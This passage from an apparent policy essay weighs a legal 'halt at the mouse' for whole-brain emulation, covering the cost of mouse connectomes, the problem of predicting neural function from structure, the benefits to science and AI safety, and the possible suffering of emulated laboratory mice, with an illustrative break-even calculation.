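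Work on the fly would not show whether its results carry over to vertebrates. Glutamate, for example, usually excites neurons in fish and mammals but often inhibits them in flies, so a rule learned from fly synapses could mislabel an excitatory mouse neuron as inhibitory. Fish also share the basic plan of the mammalian nervous system, including a cerebellum and a spinal cord, but lack the layered cortex. Someone who wants to stop before the fish can fairly argue that general questions about method should be studied in the fly first. But without the fish, researchers would have to go straight from an insect to a mouse on the questions that matter most to emulating mammals, without having checked their assumptions in any vertebrate brain.

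## The mouse, and what stopping there would cost

The larval zebrafish is the last animal in the sequence whose whole brain researchers can watch at work. A mouse's brain has more than 5,000 times the volume and isn't transparent, so microscopes can't reach most of its neurons. The mouse is also the first animal in the sequence whose emulation would be of much use to medicine, and the first that nearly everyone believes can suffer. A legislature might therefore want to stop there. A "halt at the mouse" could mean that no mouse emulation may run, or that only emulations beyond the mouse are banned, and the two rules would have very different drawbacks.

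### One cubic millimetre, and the next ten

In 2016 the American government began a project called MICrONS to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Zimmer (2025), writing in the *New York Times*, put the cost at $100 million. The researchers first recorded about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse's visual cortex, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes over six days. They then mapped the same tissue with electron microscopes. Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025) reports that the work took nine years.

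The tissue holds an estimated 120,000 neurons, and software has found 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had corrected about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, and so confirmed some 500,000 connections, about one for every thousand synapses the software found.

The next step is ten times larger. In 2023 NIH launched BRAIN CONNECTS, with 11 grants expected to total $150 million over five years. One team, led by Harvard, chose to map ten cubic millimetres of the hippocampus. Google Research, a partner, describes the project as a test of whether the methods can scale to a whole mouse brain. Changes in NIH's priorities seem to have disrupted the funding in early 2025, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the technical work appeared to be continuing without it.

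Another team, led by the Allen Institute, plans to image up to ten cubic millimetres of a loop that joins the cortex to deeper regions. It intends to run two electron microscopes, each with 91 beams, for five years. To image the entire brain in the same time, it would need 40 to 50 of these microscopes.

Adding more microscopes won't solve the problem of recording activity, because light scatters in brain tissue and a microscope can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings sample about a million neurons twice a second, which gives 2 million readings a second. Sampling all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would produce 14 billion, or 7,000 times as many. The mouse's head must also be held still during these recordings. A mouse that moves freely can carry only a tiny microscope, which records about a thousand neurons.

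Electrodes reach deeper but record fewer cells. Eleven collaborating laboratories used them to sample 267 brain areas in 115 mice, but a single experiment records a few thousand neurons at most. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that no foreseeable technology will record the whole mouse brain at once, with the speculative exception of "neural dust", tiny sensors scattered through the tissue.

### Why the estimated price of a map has fallen

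*Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British charity that funds research, proposes a complete wiring map of the mouse brain as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. It identifies proofreading as the most expensive step, requiring around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons gives the report's other figures in *Building Brains on a Computer*: $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading, and up to 17 years of work.

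Schons writes that these numbers once made brain emulation seem absurd to him. In 2026 he argued that a map was possible in about five years for $100 million, because of three advances:

1. **Expansion microscopy** soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells, which enlarges it up to twenty times. Light microscopes can then resolve synapses, and stains can show which proteins are present. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops these methods, estimates that imaging this way costs a tenth as much as electron microscopy.
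2. **Protein barcodes**, also from E11 Bio, give neurons different combinations of 18 added proteins, which antibodies make visible. If software loses track of a fibre, it can find the same combination further on and rejoin the pieces. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.
3. **PATHFINDER**, an AI tool from Google, learned from thousands of corrected neurons what a real neuron looks like. It rejects joins that would give a cell an implausible shape. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold.

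Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 80 gives about $90–260 million, and a tenth of its imaging cost is $20–30 million. The total is roughly $110–290 million, so $100 million is slightly below the bottom of the range. Barcodes might lower the total further, but they and PATHFINDER correct many of the same errors, so their savings can't simply be multiplied. Later in the same essay, Schons himself gives what seems a better estimate, with a first mouse map costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and further maps in the tens of millions.

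The starting figure is uncertain too. Schons puts proofreading at about $1,000 per rodent neuron today. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion, over three times Wellcome's upper figure. The gap may arise because researchers have mostly proofread large cortical cells, whereas about three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small.

The lowest figures also come from people with a stake in the project. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio expects a price of $100 million in five years. IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment*, which argues for such a map, suggests a price closer to $30 million in the near future. E11 Bio's published test covered about 1/50,000 of a mouse brain, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work on a whole one.

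| Estimate | What it covers | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, with costs as Schons reports them | Wiring map by electron microscopy | $7–21 billion | Up to 17 years |
| Schons, opening claim | Wiring map by newer methods | About $100 million | About five years |
| Schons, later in the essay | First wiring map, with proofreading mostly automated | Low hundreds of millions | — |
| IFP | Wiring map by newer methods | Nearer $30 million | Near future |
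| Schons | A convincing mouse emulation | About $1 billion, perhaps ten times more | 2030s, perhaps ten years later |
| Eon Systems, according to The Decoder | Emulation of 70 million neurons | — | Within two years |

The last row looks out of place. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports Eon's two-year target, which would fall in early 2028 if counted from the fly demonstration. In his date for an emulation, Schons assumes that someone will first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, which he expects to take three to eight years. NIH's programme aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map in place by 2033.

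Eon could still announce a model in 2028. Without a map, it would have to fill in the wiring by statistical rules, as the Fugaku team did for the cortex, and the result would fall short of a minimal emulation. A ban that relied on the company's description of the model, rather than on what the model contains, would still stop it. Anders Sandberg, one of Eon's listed advisers, has thought about what a real mouse emulation would be owed.

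### Predicting activity that nobody can record

Even a perfect wiring map would leave most of a model's parameters unknown, because electron microscopes reveal little about a synapse's receptors or a cell's ion channels. A mouse emulation would have 700 billion parameters at 10,000 per neuron, which is near the top of Schons's range for simple models.

In a worm or a larval fish, researchers can hope to set these values from recordings of nearly every neuron. In a mouse, they must use structure and chemistry to predict how most neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call the mouse the critical test case for the structure-to-function problem. If researchers can't solve that problem in the mouse, they have no obvious way to emulate a monkey or a human, whose brains are even harder to record.

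A solution would probably take the following form:

1. Researchers record a piece of tissue in a living mouse, then map the same piece, as MICrONS did. Ideally they also stain it for receptors and other proteins.
2. They train a model to predict how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and proteins.
3. They test the predictions on neurons the model hasn't seen, then in other brain regions and other mice.
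4. If the predictions hold, they apply them to the neurons that nobody can record.

Nobody has completed the third step. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a study to find the smallest set of proteins that predicts how a synapse behaves. Schons calls the whole approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored, and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs.

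An Allen Institute model from 2020 shows how a good fit can mislead. It has about 52,000 detailed neurons in a column of visual cortex, with 179,000 simpler ones around them. The builders adjusted its connections until the firing in each layer matched recordings from live mice, and independent experiments later confirmed some of its predictions. But other researchers found that the flow of electric current at different depths in the model didn't match the flow in mice. They improved the match by changing some connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

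More than one answer had fit the firing rates, and only a second kind of measurement exposed the error. Most regions of a whole-brain model could not be checked this way, because nobody would have recorded them in detail. A rule learned in visual cortex might also fail in the brainstem, where the cells and their chemistry differ. Spot checks with electrodes could catch large mistakes in deep regions, but perhaps not small ones.

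Training directly on activity doesn't avoid the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. It can predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to new films, and its builders adapted it to new mice by retraining only its inputs and outputs. But it needs recordings from every region it predicts, and it doesn't reproduce the circuits that generate the activity, so it is a simulation in the strict sense.

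### Two rules with the same name

The table compares the two kinds of halt, assuming the law applies to faithful whole-brain models, as a sensible fidelity line would.

| Activity | No mouse emulation may run | Mouse emulations may run, but nothing beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping mouse brains and recording from live mice | Continues under animal research law | Continues under animal research law |
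| Models of part of a mouse brain, or with statistical wiring | Continue | Continue |
| Testing whether structure predicts function | Only in pieces of tissue | In pieces and across the whole brain |
| Faithful models of a whole mouse brain | Stop | Continue, presumably under licence |
| Faithful models of a monkey or human brain | Stop | Stop |
| Mapping human tissue, and models trained on human data | Continue | Continue |

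The stricter halt would still allow much of the work on the structure-to-function problem, which may be more than its opponents expect. The cubic millimetre of visual cortex has about as many neurons as a fly's brain, and researchers have both its wiring and recordings of its activity. They could model that tissue, predict each neuron's behaviour from structure, and compare the predictions with the recordings from the living mouse.

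They would lose any test that depends on the whole brain. A piece of cortex is cut off from most of its inputs. The Swiss Blue Brain Project had to inject noise in place of the missing inputs in its model of 4.2 million neurons in rat cortex. Such a model can't wake up, get hungry or learn its way round a maze. If the wiring map and the rule for predicting function were both slightly wrong, the errors might cancel out in a small piece and show up only when all the pieces ran together.

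The looser halt would allow those tests but rule out emulating monkeys and humans. Mice are a poor guide to some of what researchers would lose. They rely on sight so little that Zanichelli and colleagues say they would count as legally blind, and no mouse emulation could report a delusion or a loss of hope. Research on human brains would continue by other means. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data to be collected over five years, though questions remain about whether it is useful or feasible. A model trained on recordings need not copy the brain's internal causes, so neither halt would necessarily stop it.

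The looser halt would also be harder to keep. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a working mouse emulation to trigger massive investment in human emulation. By then the methods would exist, and the people who had paid for them would have strong reason to lobby for human emulation, much as embryo researchers sought a change to the 14-day limit once they came close to it. So even someone who cares only about preventing human emulation has a reason to prefer the stricter halt. The counterargument is that a legislature would have better evidence about human emulation after seeing how a mouse emulation behaved.

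### What science would lose

Most of the benefits scientists claim for this work come from the map. Princeton University expects the cubic millimetre to help researchers study autism and schizophrenia, and Wellcome predicts that a whole-brain map would have a major impact on basic and medical research. If later maps cost tens of millions of dollars each, laboratories could compare the wiring of healthy mice with that of mice bred to have a disease. Neither halt would prevent this, because a map isn't a running model.

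Partial models can also do some of what people hope emulations will do. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that researchers could use the Fugaku cortex to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages a network. The results might be wrong because the model's wiring is statistical, but a halt on faithful emulations wouldn't affect the model.

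A whole-brain emulation would let researchers repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with a live mouse. They could save the state of the model, silence one type of cell throughout the brain, watch what happened, then restore the saved state and silence another type. This would be a big advantage for answering questions about causes, such as which of several changes in a diseased brain produces the symptoms.

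Drug testing is a weaker part of the case, at least for the first emulations. Chemists have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides, and researchers have sensors for only a handful. They can't yet measure what most of these signals do in a living animal, let alone model them. Schons hopes that scientists will run some experiments digitally before trying them in live animals, including in mental health research. Mouse emulations might help with epilepsy or movement disorders, where the wiring matters a great deal, well before they could predict the effects of a new antidepressant.

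Under the stricter halt, science would therefore lose a powerful tool for studying causes, and medicine would lose a benefit that is probably further off than the first working emulation. In 2026 a ban on running the model would cause almost no loss, because there is no whole-brain map to build it from. The loss would become large once someone had completed a map and solved the structure-to-function problem.

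### What AI safety would lose

Some people want brain emulation as a way to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Schons says this was his main motive when he began. He thought AI whose thought and behaviour came directly from human brains might share human values, but the speed of AI development has made him less certain. The argument involves three separate claims, and stopping at the mouse would affect them differently.

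The least ambitious claim is that brain data could help researchers align AI, meaning get it to pursue what people actually want. IFP proposes its map for this purpose. The usual reasoning is that mammals learn most of their behaviour but don't have to learn that injury is bad or that warmth is good. Older parts of the brain signal this and so steer what the rest learns. By switching neurons on and off with light, researchers have already found cells involved in parental care and aggression in mice. If a map showed how such cells lead a mother mouse to look after her pups, researchers might learn from it how to train an AI to care about people.

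This idea depends on many uncertain steps. An AI trained on text and computer tasks learns very differently from a mouse, and a mechanism that produces care for pups might not produce anything useful in such an AI. But the idea needs only a map and recordings from live animals, so most of the work could continue even under the stricter halt. Researchers would lose the chance to test their account of the reward circuits in a running copy of the whole brain.

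The next claim is that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to understand and align. A mouse emulation could teach engineers something about how a mammal's brain controls attention or learns from few examples. It could also make AI more capable without making it safer, since those abilities aren't specifically human. Mice have no moral views to copy, so whatever this approach offers for human values depends on human brains, and either halt would leave only partial models and recordings of them.

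The most ambitious claim is that emulated people, which both halts would forbid, could be an alternative to other kinds of AI. A government might trust copies of careful, well-known individuals more than a system nobody fully understands.

### If advanced AI arrives first

Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is the late 2040s, and he allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. Many people who work on AI expect systems that can do most human intellectual work long before then. If they are right, emulated people would arrive too late to be an alternative.

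Advanced AI would speed up some steps of emulation more than others. It could trace neurons and write simulation software, but it couldn't do much to speed up the chemistry that preserves, expands and stains tissue, and it would still need thousands of microscopes to be built. A human emulation would therefore take at least months, and probably much longer. Emulation work done before advanced AI exists would shorten that time only a little, because the AI would redo most of the analysis better.

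Human emulation would also be expensive. Schons estimates that an emulation with the simplest simulated neurons would need 20,000 GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. The same hardware could run a great many copies of an ordinary AI model. The emulation might also be untrustworthy. Drugs and lack of sleep can change a person's judgement, so a copy with slightly wrong brain chemistry might behave quite unlike the person everyone had agreed to trust.

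On these assumptions, a halt at the mouse would set AI safety back very little. The conclusion changes if governments stop the development of other AI for decades but leave emulation legal, or if AI progress otherwise stalls. Human emulation might then have time to matter, and researchers would want to validate the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain to copy it. A government would have to repeal either halt before it could emulate anyone, and after the stricter one it would also have years of mouse work to catch up on. This is a real drawback, but it depends on an unusual future in which countries manage to restrain AI and still want emulated people.

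It is reasonable for safety research to prepare for unlikely futures when the stakes are high enough. This supports funding brain maps and tests on small animals, which would shorten the path in every scenario, but it is a much weaker reason to run a mouse emulation as soon as possible.

### The welfare case for stopping

Doubt about whether flies can suffer lowered the odds for an emulated fly. There is almost no such doubt about mice, so the main uncertainty is whether software can feel. If there is a one-in-five chance that a faithful emulation feels what its original felt, the chance that an emulated mouse could suffer is almost one in five, compared with one in 25 for the fly. Few regulators in any other field would ignore a risk that large.

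If the risk is real, copying increases the harm. A simple mouse model would fit on a portable drive, so making a copy would cost almost nothing, but Schons estimates that running each mouse would take about 20 GPUs. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs could run 5,000 emulated mice at once. Hardware limits the number for now, though cheaper hardware would raise it, and the mice could run day and night for as long as someone paid for the electricity.

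The structure-to-function problem adds a worry specific to mammals. Pain, hunger and arousal depend partly on regions deep in the brain, where microscopes can't follow individual neurons in a living mouse. The builders would have to infer how those cells behave and could check only a sample with electrodes. So an early mouse emulation could have an accurate visual cortex but a badly inaccurate system for regulating distress. It might see normally and be in constant pain, or feel nothing at all, and its builders might struggle to tell which.

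This is a better argument for delaying the first run than for a permanent ban, because evidence could answer it. A regulator could refuse a licence until the rules for predicting function had worked in the larval fish and in mapped pieces of mouse brain, and had then passed electrode tests in the deep regions that matter for pain. Until someone has a complete map, the delay would hardly slow researchers. It would also be relatively easy to enforce, since Wellcome expects only a handful of centres in the world will ever image a whole mouse brain. Enforcement would get harder once they published the data, because laboratories anywhere could then try to build the model.

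## Emulated laboratory animals: what they could replace and what they might suffer

Mouse emulations might spare live mice, which is one reason to allow them despite that risk. British law requires animal researchers to follow three principles, the 3Rs, defined in the UK government's *Replacing animals in science* (2025). Replacement means using a scientifically sound alternative instead of animals. Reduction means using the fewest animals that will answer the question. Refinement means changing the experiments and the housing so that the animals suffer less.

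A mouse emulation could help with all three. Researchers could run an experiment on it instead of on mice, or try fifty versions of an experiment in software and repeat only the best two in live animals. They might also learn from it that they could stop a painful experiment a day earlier without losing anything. But if the emulation can suffer, the 3Rs should apply to it too. Otherwise, replacing a mouse may only move the suffering to an emulation, which no official statistics cover.

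### How many animals, and how many for brain research

In 2023, the latest year with European figures, laboratories in the EU and Norway used 7.97 million animals, not counting reuse. This was almost 10% fewer than in 2018, according to the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026). Without Norway the total was 6.42 million, according to EARA's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research*. For Great Britain, the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) counts 2.54 million procedures, the fewest in any year under the 1986 Act.

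The two totals measure different things. The British one includes 1.22 million procedures for breeding genetically altered animals, which the European one leaves out.

| | EU and Norway, 2023 | Great Britain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.97 million animals | 2.54 million procedures |
| Share of mice | 45% | 56% of experiments, about 70% with breeding |
| Basic research on the nervous system | 633,000 uses | About 170,000 procedures |
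| Severe | 8.7% of uses | 1.3% of experiments |

The nervous system is the largest field of basic research in both places. European laboratories also recorded 239,000 uses of animals in applied research on nervous and mental disorders, which brings brain research to about 11% of all uses. Brain research is also harsher than average, with about 14% of the uses in basic nervous-system research being severe.

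Even a perfect mouse emulation could replace only part of this work, because some of it uses rats, fish or monkeys. Tests that regulators require make up 13% of European uses, and a brain model would do little for most of them because it can't show, for example, whether a substance damages the liver.

### Policies that favour non-animal methods

American and British authorities adopted policies in 2025 to reduce these numbers. On 10 April the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, announced plans to phase out animal-testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies and other drugs, according to BiopharmaTrend's *NIH launches initiative to prioritize human based research technologies*. The FDA has since launched a pilot programme, according to Axios' *NIH moves to reduce animal testing in research* (2026).

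Later that month, NIH (2025) said it would favour human-based research and reduce the use of animals in the work it funds. In July, NIH ended funding calls that support only animal models, though it says applicants may still propose any model they think appropriate. In June 2026, NIH (2026) created an office to develop and validate non-animal methods.

The British strategy of November 2025 is more ambitious: its long-term aim is to end the use of animals in science in all but exceptional circumstances. The government promised a £30 million research hub and a new national centre to validate alternatives.

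These policies encourage computer models in general, but they don't obviously favor mouse emulation. In July 2025, NIH included "computational and artificial intelligence-based approaches" in its examples of acceptable methods, without singling out the brain. The description in NIH's *Office of Research Innovation, Validation, and Application (ORIVA)* is broad enough to cover a brain model, but it refers to models of human systems. The British strategy mentions clusters of human cells that scientists use to study how synapses connect, and predicts that AI will eventually make some kind of "virtual humans" possible.

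The emphasis on human biology weakens the case for emulating a mouse. One of the successes in the British strategy is a model of human heart cells from the University of Oxford and the drug company Janssen. The researchers tested 62 drugs and reference compounds on 1,213 simulated cells and predicted dangerous heart rhythms with 89% accuracy, whereas animal studies had reached 75% at best. A perfect model of an animal's heart would presumably have been no better than the animal, and a perfect mouse emulation would likewise mislead researchers about people wherever real mice do.

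A mouse emulation would count as an alternative method in Britain, because the definition covers methods "which do not use protected animals". British law, like the European directive, also requires researchers to use validated alternatives where they exist. If nobody amended these rules, researchers could one day have to experiment on a mouse emulation that had no legal protection.

The British Neuroscience Association (2025) argued that non-animal methods can't yet reproduce the cell interactions behind memory, emotion and decision-making. POST, which briefs the British Parliament on science, says alternatives still fall short for studying behaviour, ageing and interactions across the whole body. A faithful whole-brain emulation might fill some of the gaps that cells in a dish can't. But people think a mouse has feelings largely because of its memory, emotion and decision-making.

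### The accuracy dilemma

*How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), IEET's summary of a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect software copy as "the ideal lab animal", then raises the question of whether an experiment too painful for a real animal might also be too painful for the copy.

The forced swim test makes it hard to avoid asking what an emulated mouse might suffer. Experimenters put a mouse in water that it can't climb out of and time how long it struggles before it floats. Antidepressants tend to make mice struggle for longer. The Home Office recorded 93 forced swims in 2025, 53 of them in a memory test that also uses a water tank. The UK government wants to stop licensing the forced swim test as a model of depression.

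An emulated mouse could replace a live one in the forced swim test. But to predict the effect of a new kind of antidepressant, the emulation would have to stop struggling in the water for the same reasons a mouse does, and the drug would have to act on the same circuits. If those circuits produce something like despair in a mouse, the emulations that best predict the drug's effect would also be the most likely to feel something similar.

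The same reasoning applies to a pain study:

1. A model can replace mice in the study only if it responds to injury and to painkillers as a mouse would, including in ways nobody has tested yet.
2. The most reliable way to achieve this is to copy the processes that produce the mouse's responses.
3. Those processes are a large part of the reason for thinking that the mouse feels pain.
4. So the better the model is for the study, the more reason there is to think that it feels pain too.

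The second step is open to challenge. A network trained on decades of results from pain experiments might predict how mice will respond to a new drug without copying anything inside a mouse. Such a network would raise much less concern. But it would probably work best for drugs that resemble old ones, and laboratories would still need live mice or an emulation to test drugs that work in a new way.

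Someone who thinks only living tissue can feel would reject the fourth step and welcome the result, because an accurate emulation would then be an ideal laboratory animal that raised no moral concerns. A regulator can't assume that this view is right. To get an emulation accepted as a substitute for mice, a laboratory would have to submit evidence that the emulation's pain system works like a mouse's, and a welfare inspector could use the same evidence to argue that the emulation might suffer.

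Some uses largely avoid the dilemma. A model of a single circuit, such as one that controls a spinal reflex, can be very accurate without containing anything that looks like a subject of experience. Seizure research can use a model cortex with statistical wiring, such as the Fugaku model. Researchers could also emulate a mouse under general anaesthesia for experiments from which the animal never wakes, which account for about 251,000 uses of animals a year in Europe. The builders would need a good model of the anaesthetic, but a mistake would show up as activity that looked too much like waking.

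Unfortunately, the uses that escape are mostly those in which animals suffer least. People would most like to replace the 88,000 severe uses in basic nervous-system research, but many of these uses probably depend on the animal being in a bad state.

### An illustrative calculation

Emulation could still be an improvement, because a live mouse in a painful experiment almost certainly suffers and an emulated one might not. Whether replacing live mice reduces suffering overall depends mostly on how often people run the emulation.

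The calculation below uses invented numbers. Let N be the number of live procedures avoided, B the number of mice used to build and check the model, R the number of emulation runs, and p the probability that the emulation can suffer. Let w be the suffering in one run, if the emulation can suffer, relative to the suffering in one live procedure. For simplicity, each mouse in B counts as one procedure. Replacement reduces expected suffering if

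B + p × w × R < N.

Suppose the emulation avoids 100,000 live procedures (N), about a sixth of Europe's yearly total for basic nervous-system research, and building it takes 20,000 mice (B). The chance that it can suffer is one in five (p = 0.2), and if it can, a run is as bad as a live procedure (w = 1). If each run replaces one live procedure, the expected suffering equals that of 20,000 + (100,000 × 0.2) = 40,000 live procedures, 60% less than without the emulation. The break-even point is R = (N − B) / (p × w) = 400,000 runs, or four for every live procedure avoided.

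Live mice cost money to breed and house, which limits how many experiments a laboratory does. An extra run of an emulation needs only computing time, so researchers would have little reason to stop at four runs. The table shows how quickly a data centre running 5,000 emulated mice at once would reach the break-even point if each run lasted a day. Running that many at once would take about 100,000 GPUs, as estimated earlier.

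| Probability that the emulation can suffer | Runs at break-even | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 80,000 | 16 days |
| 1 in 5 | 400,000 | 80 days |
| 1 in 100 | 8 million | About 4 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 million | About 44 years |

A small laboratory with 1,000 GPUs could emulate only 50 mice at a time and would take about 22 years to complete 400,000 runs. So cheap copying is a serious problem mainly for large operators, at least at present hardware prices.

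Several assumptions could be wrong in either direction. If most runs are painless or last only a minute, w might be 0.01, which would raise the break-even point a hundredfold. Avoiding an experiment on a genetically altered mouse may also make it unnecessary to breed others, so N could be too low. But laboratories often use alternative methods alongside animals, in which case the runs replace fewer live procedures than their number suggests.

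B is also uncertain, and the mice in it suffer before anyone benefits. Gizmodo notes that building accurate simulations will probably require laboratory animals. To emulate a mouse, researchers would need animals for wiring maps, recordings, and the tests an inspector would want. If the emulation didn't work, these animals would have suffered for no benefit.

The one-in-five probability applies to all the runs together, because this kind of software either can suffer or can't. Four hundred thousand runs would therefore carry an 80% chance of causing no suffering in the software and a 20% chance of causing four times as much as the live procedures they replace. The mice used to build the emulation would suffer in either case. Anyone who gives extra weight to very bad outcomes should set the limit on runs well below the break-even point for expected suffering.

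The calculation leaves out what researchers learn from the extra runs, which might justify some risk. An authority could weigh that when it considers a licence application, but it would need to approve a total number of runs, or a total amount of simulated time in painful conditions. Exact repeats should be the easiest runs to cut. If a model gives the same result every time from the same starting point and inputs, one laboratory can publish a recording of the run, and others needn't repeat it.

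### What condition an emulated mouse might be in

The calculation assumes that an emulated mouse suffers only because of experiments, but an early emulation might suffer even when nobody is experimenting on it.

A brain constantly receives signals from the lungs, gut, joints and skin. If an emulation has no body, or a crude one, its builders have to decide what signal, if any, each missing nerve should carry. When carbon dioxide builds up in a person's blood, the person feels suffocated. An emulation with the wrong value for carbon dioxide might feel that it was suffocating even if it had no lungs. An emulation without a body might also feel bodily pain, since people who lose a limb often feel pain where it used to be.

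Missing hormones could have similar effects. Mice that can't make leptin, a hormone from fat tissue that signals to the brain how much energy the body has stored, eat as if they were starving. An emulation without leptin might be permanently hungry. Once the builders noticed, they could easily fix this by setting leptin to the level of a well-fed mouse. But there are many such signals, and the builders could overlook a missing one because an emulated mouse can't tell them what is wrong.

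Random wiring errors would probably dull experience more often than they intensified it, because distress needs organised circuits. Systematic errors are more worrying. If software mistook many inhibitory cells for excitatory ones, activity could build up until the model had a seizure. A seizure across the whole brain usually makes a person unconscious, which fits Sandberg's guess that a model in permanent seizure wouldn't be conscious. But people often remain conscious during seizures that stay in one region, and some feel intense fear. An emulation with a small persistent seizure could therefore be worse off than one with a large seizure, and its builders would be less likely to notice the seizure.

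Running an emulation slowly shouldn't by itself change how anything feels to it. But if a model running at a tenth of normal speed controlled a robot in the real world, events would appear to happen ten times too fast, and the robot's legs would be out of step with the brain's commands. A simulated body that runs at the same speed as the brain avoids this.

Deliberately altering an emulation could also change how it feels. *The Mousing Problem* cites three strains of genetically altered mice to argue that an animal's emotional life depends more on how researchers raise its intelligence than on how intelligent it becomes. The preprint is a weak source, but a laboratory that alters an emulated mouse to improve its memory should still check whether the change has made the mouse more anxious or more sensitive to pain.

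### The first minds and their defects

Metzinger is writing about this stage of development when he argues that the first conscious machines would experience their own defects. A fault in an ordinary machine only makes it work badly. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, he adds that conscious machines would have "no political lobby" and nobody to represent them on ethics committees.

The argument seems stronger for minds that engineers design from scratch than for emulations. An emulation copies an evolved brain that already works, and researchers can compare the emulation with living animals. They may have no healthy version of a designed mind to compare with a faulty one.

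But to get from a wiring map to a healthy emulated mouse, builders would have to adjust billions of settings, usually by repeatedly running a model, measuring how it differs from the animal and changing the settings. Carboncopies lists the ethics of discarding imperfect emulations during this process among the field's open questions. Versions that are almost right are the most likely to both feel something and have serious faults. Development runs should therefore count towards R in the calculation above, even though they replace no live procedures. Builders could reduce the number of these runs by fitting the settings in small pieces of tissue first.

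Surgery for severe epilepsy provides a partial comparison for a brain without a body. Surgeons sometimes disconnect much of one half of a child's brain and leave it in place with its blood supply. The disconnected cortex receives nothing from the senses and can't move any muscles, so if it had experiences, nobody could tell from the child's behaviour. The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini call awareness isolated in this way, if it exists, an "island of awareness".

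In 2025 Massimini and colleagues reported recordings from children who had undergone this operation. While the children were awake, the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. This is evidence against hidden awareness in that cortex, but not proof, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams.

A disembodied whole-brain emulation would not necessarily sleep, because it would include the brainstem and other deep regions that keep the cortex awake. The operation cuts the cortex off from those regions, so the recordings are more relevant to models of the cortex alone, which might settle into a similar state. But modellers who add artificial input, as the Blue Brain Project did, could remove this reason for reassurance. The comparison also can't help settle whether software feels anything, because the tissue in the children's brains is alive.

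### The power of the operators

A healthy emulation would still depend completely on the people who ran it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one being is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. A being is less vulnerable if it has several independent providers, if the need is less important, or if rules restrict what the provider may do.

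An emulated mouse would be near the extreme on all three counts. Its operators could change its surroundings, its moods or its memories, and no other provider could step in.

Chomanski thinks this doesn't by itself make creating emulations wrong. He imagines a genie who offers to save a city's stray kittens and puppies, which would otherwise die before they could feel anything, and place them with families as pets. Accepting the offer is clearly right if everyone in the city is just and clearly wrong if everyone enjoys cruelty. In the real world, he argues, the answer depends on whether institutions can give self-interested people a reason to treat the animals well, and the same is true of animal emulations. He opposes an outright ban because it would give up the benefits of emulations and might encourage a black market.

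He is also sceptical of the usual institutions. There is little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect human research subjects, and he cites scholars who think the authorities underenforce the American Animal Welfare Act. Emulated people could pay competing agencies to protect them, but emulated animals couldn't make such contracts. He therefore suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of abused animal emulations and keep part of the damages, which would give them a financial reason to look for abuse. They would also profit when abuse occurred, and he suggests that the builders' liability insurers might help to limit this problem.

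A more basic difficulty with the proposal is that outsiders can't see what is running on a private computer, so it would work better alongside a licence than instead of one. If the licence required laboratories to publish the logs they keep for inspectors, animal welfare groups could search them and help the regulator find violations.

### Safeguards and their cost to science

Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. According to MacSurfer, he thinks virtual painkillers might work much better than real ones. In principle, a programmer could block pain signals at chosen cells without the side effects that drugs have elsewhere in the body.

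Virtual painkillers would do little harm to a study of vision or navigation. Laboratories already give painkillers to live mice after surgery, so the results would remain comparable. In a study of pain, virtual painkillers would remove what the researchers want to measure. Research on addiction or social behaviour falls in between, because the brain's own opioids affect reward and companionship as well as pain. A painkiller that acted on opioid circuits could unintentionally distort those results.

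Leaving out the pain system is hard because the brain has no single pain centre, and many of the regions involved in pain also deal with touch, attention or fear. The few people born unable to feel pain injure themselves without noticing, so an emulated mouse without pain would probably behave abnormally around danger. It might still be hungry, frightened or nauseous. This safeguard would suit a laboratory that needs an emulated mouse to run mazes, provided the laboratory doesn't claim that the mouse can't suffer.

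A laboratory could also keep its runs short. A few seconds are enough to study a reflex or a simple decision. Chronic pain, depression and addiction develop over days or weeks, so a limit of a few minutes would rule out studying them as they develop. The laboratory would also need to limit total simulated time, since a thousand one-minute runs add up to almost 17 hours.

Starting every experiment from the same saved state makes results easier to compare. If the mouse was calm when it was saved, this can also protect it, because it won't remember earlier experiments or become more afraid from one to the next. But erasing the memory doesn't undo the pain. Most people would object to an operation without anaesthetic even if a drug made them forget it afterwards. Saved states also make experiments very easy to repeat, and if the mouse was distressed when the laboratory saved it, every run will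 begin in distress.
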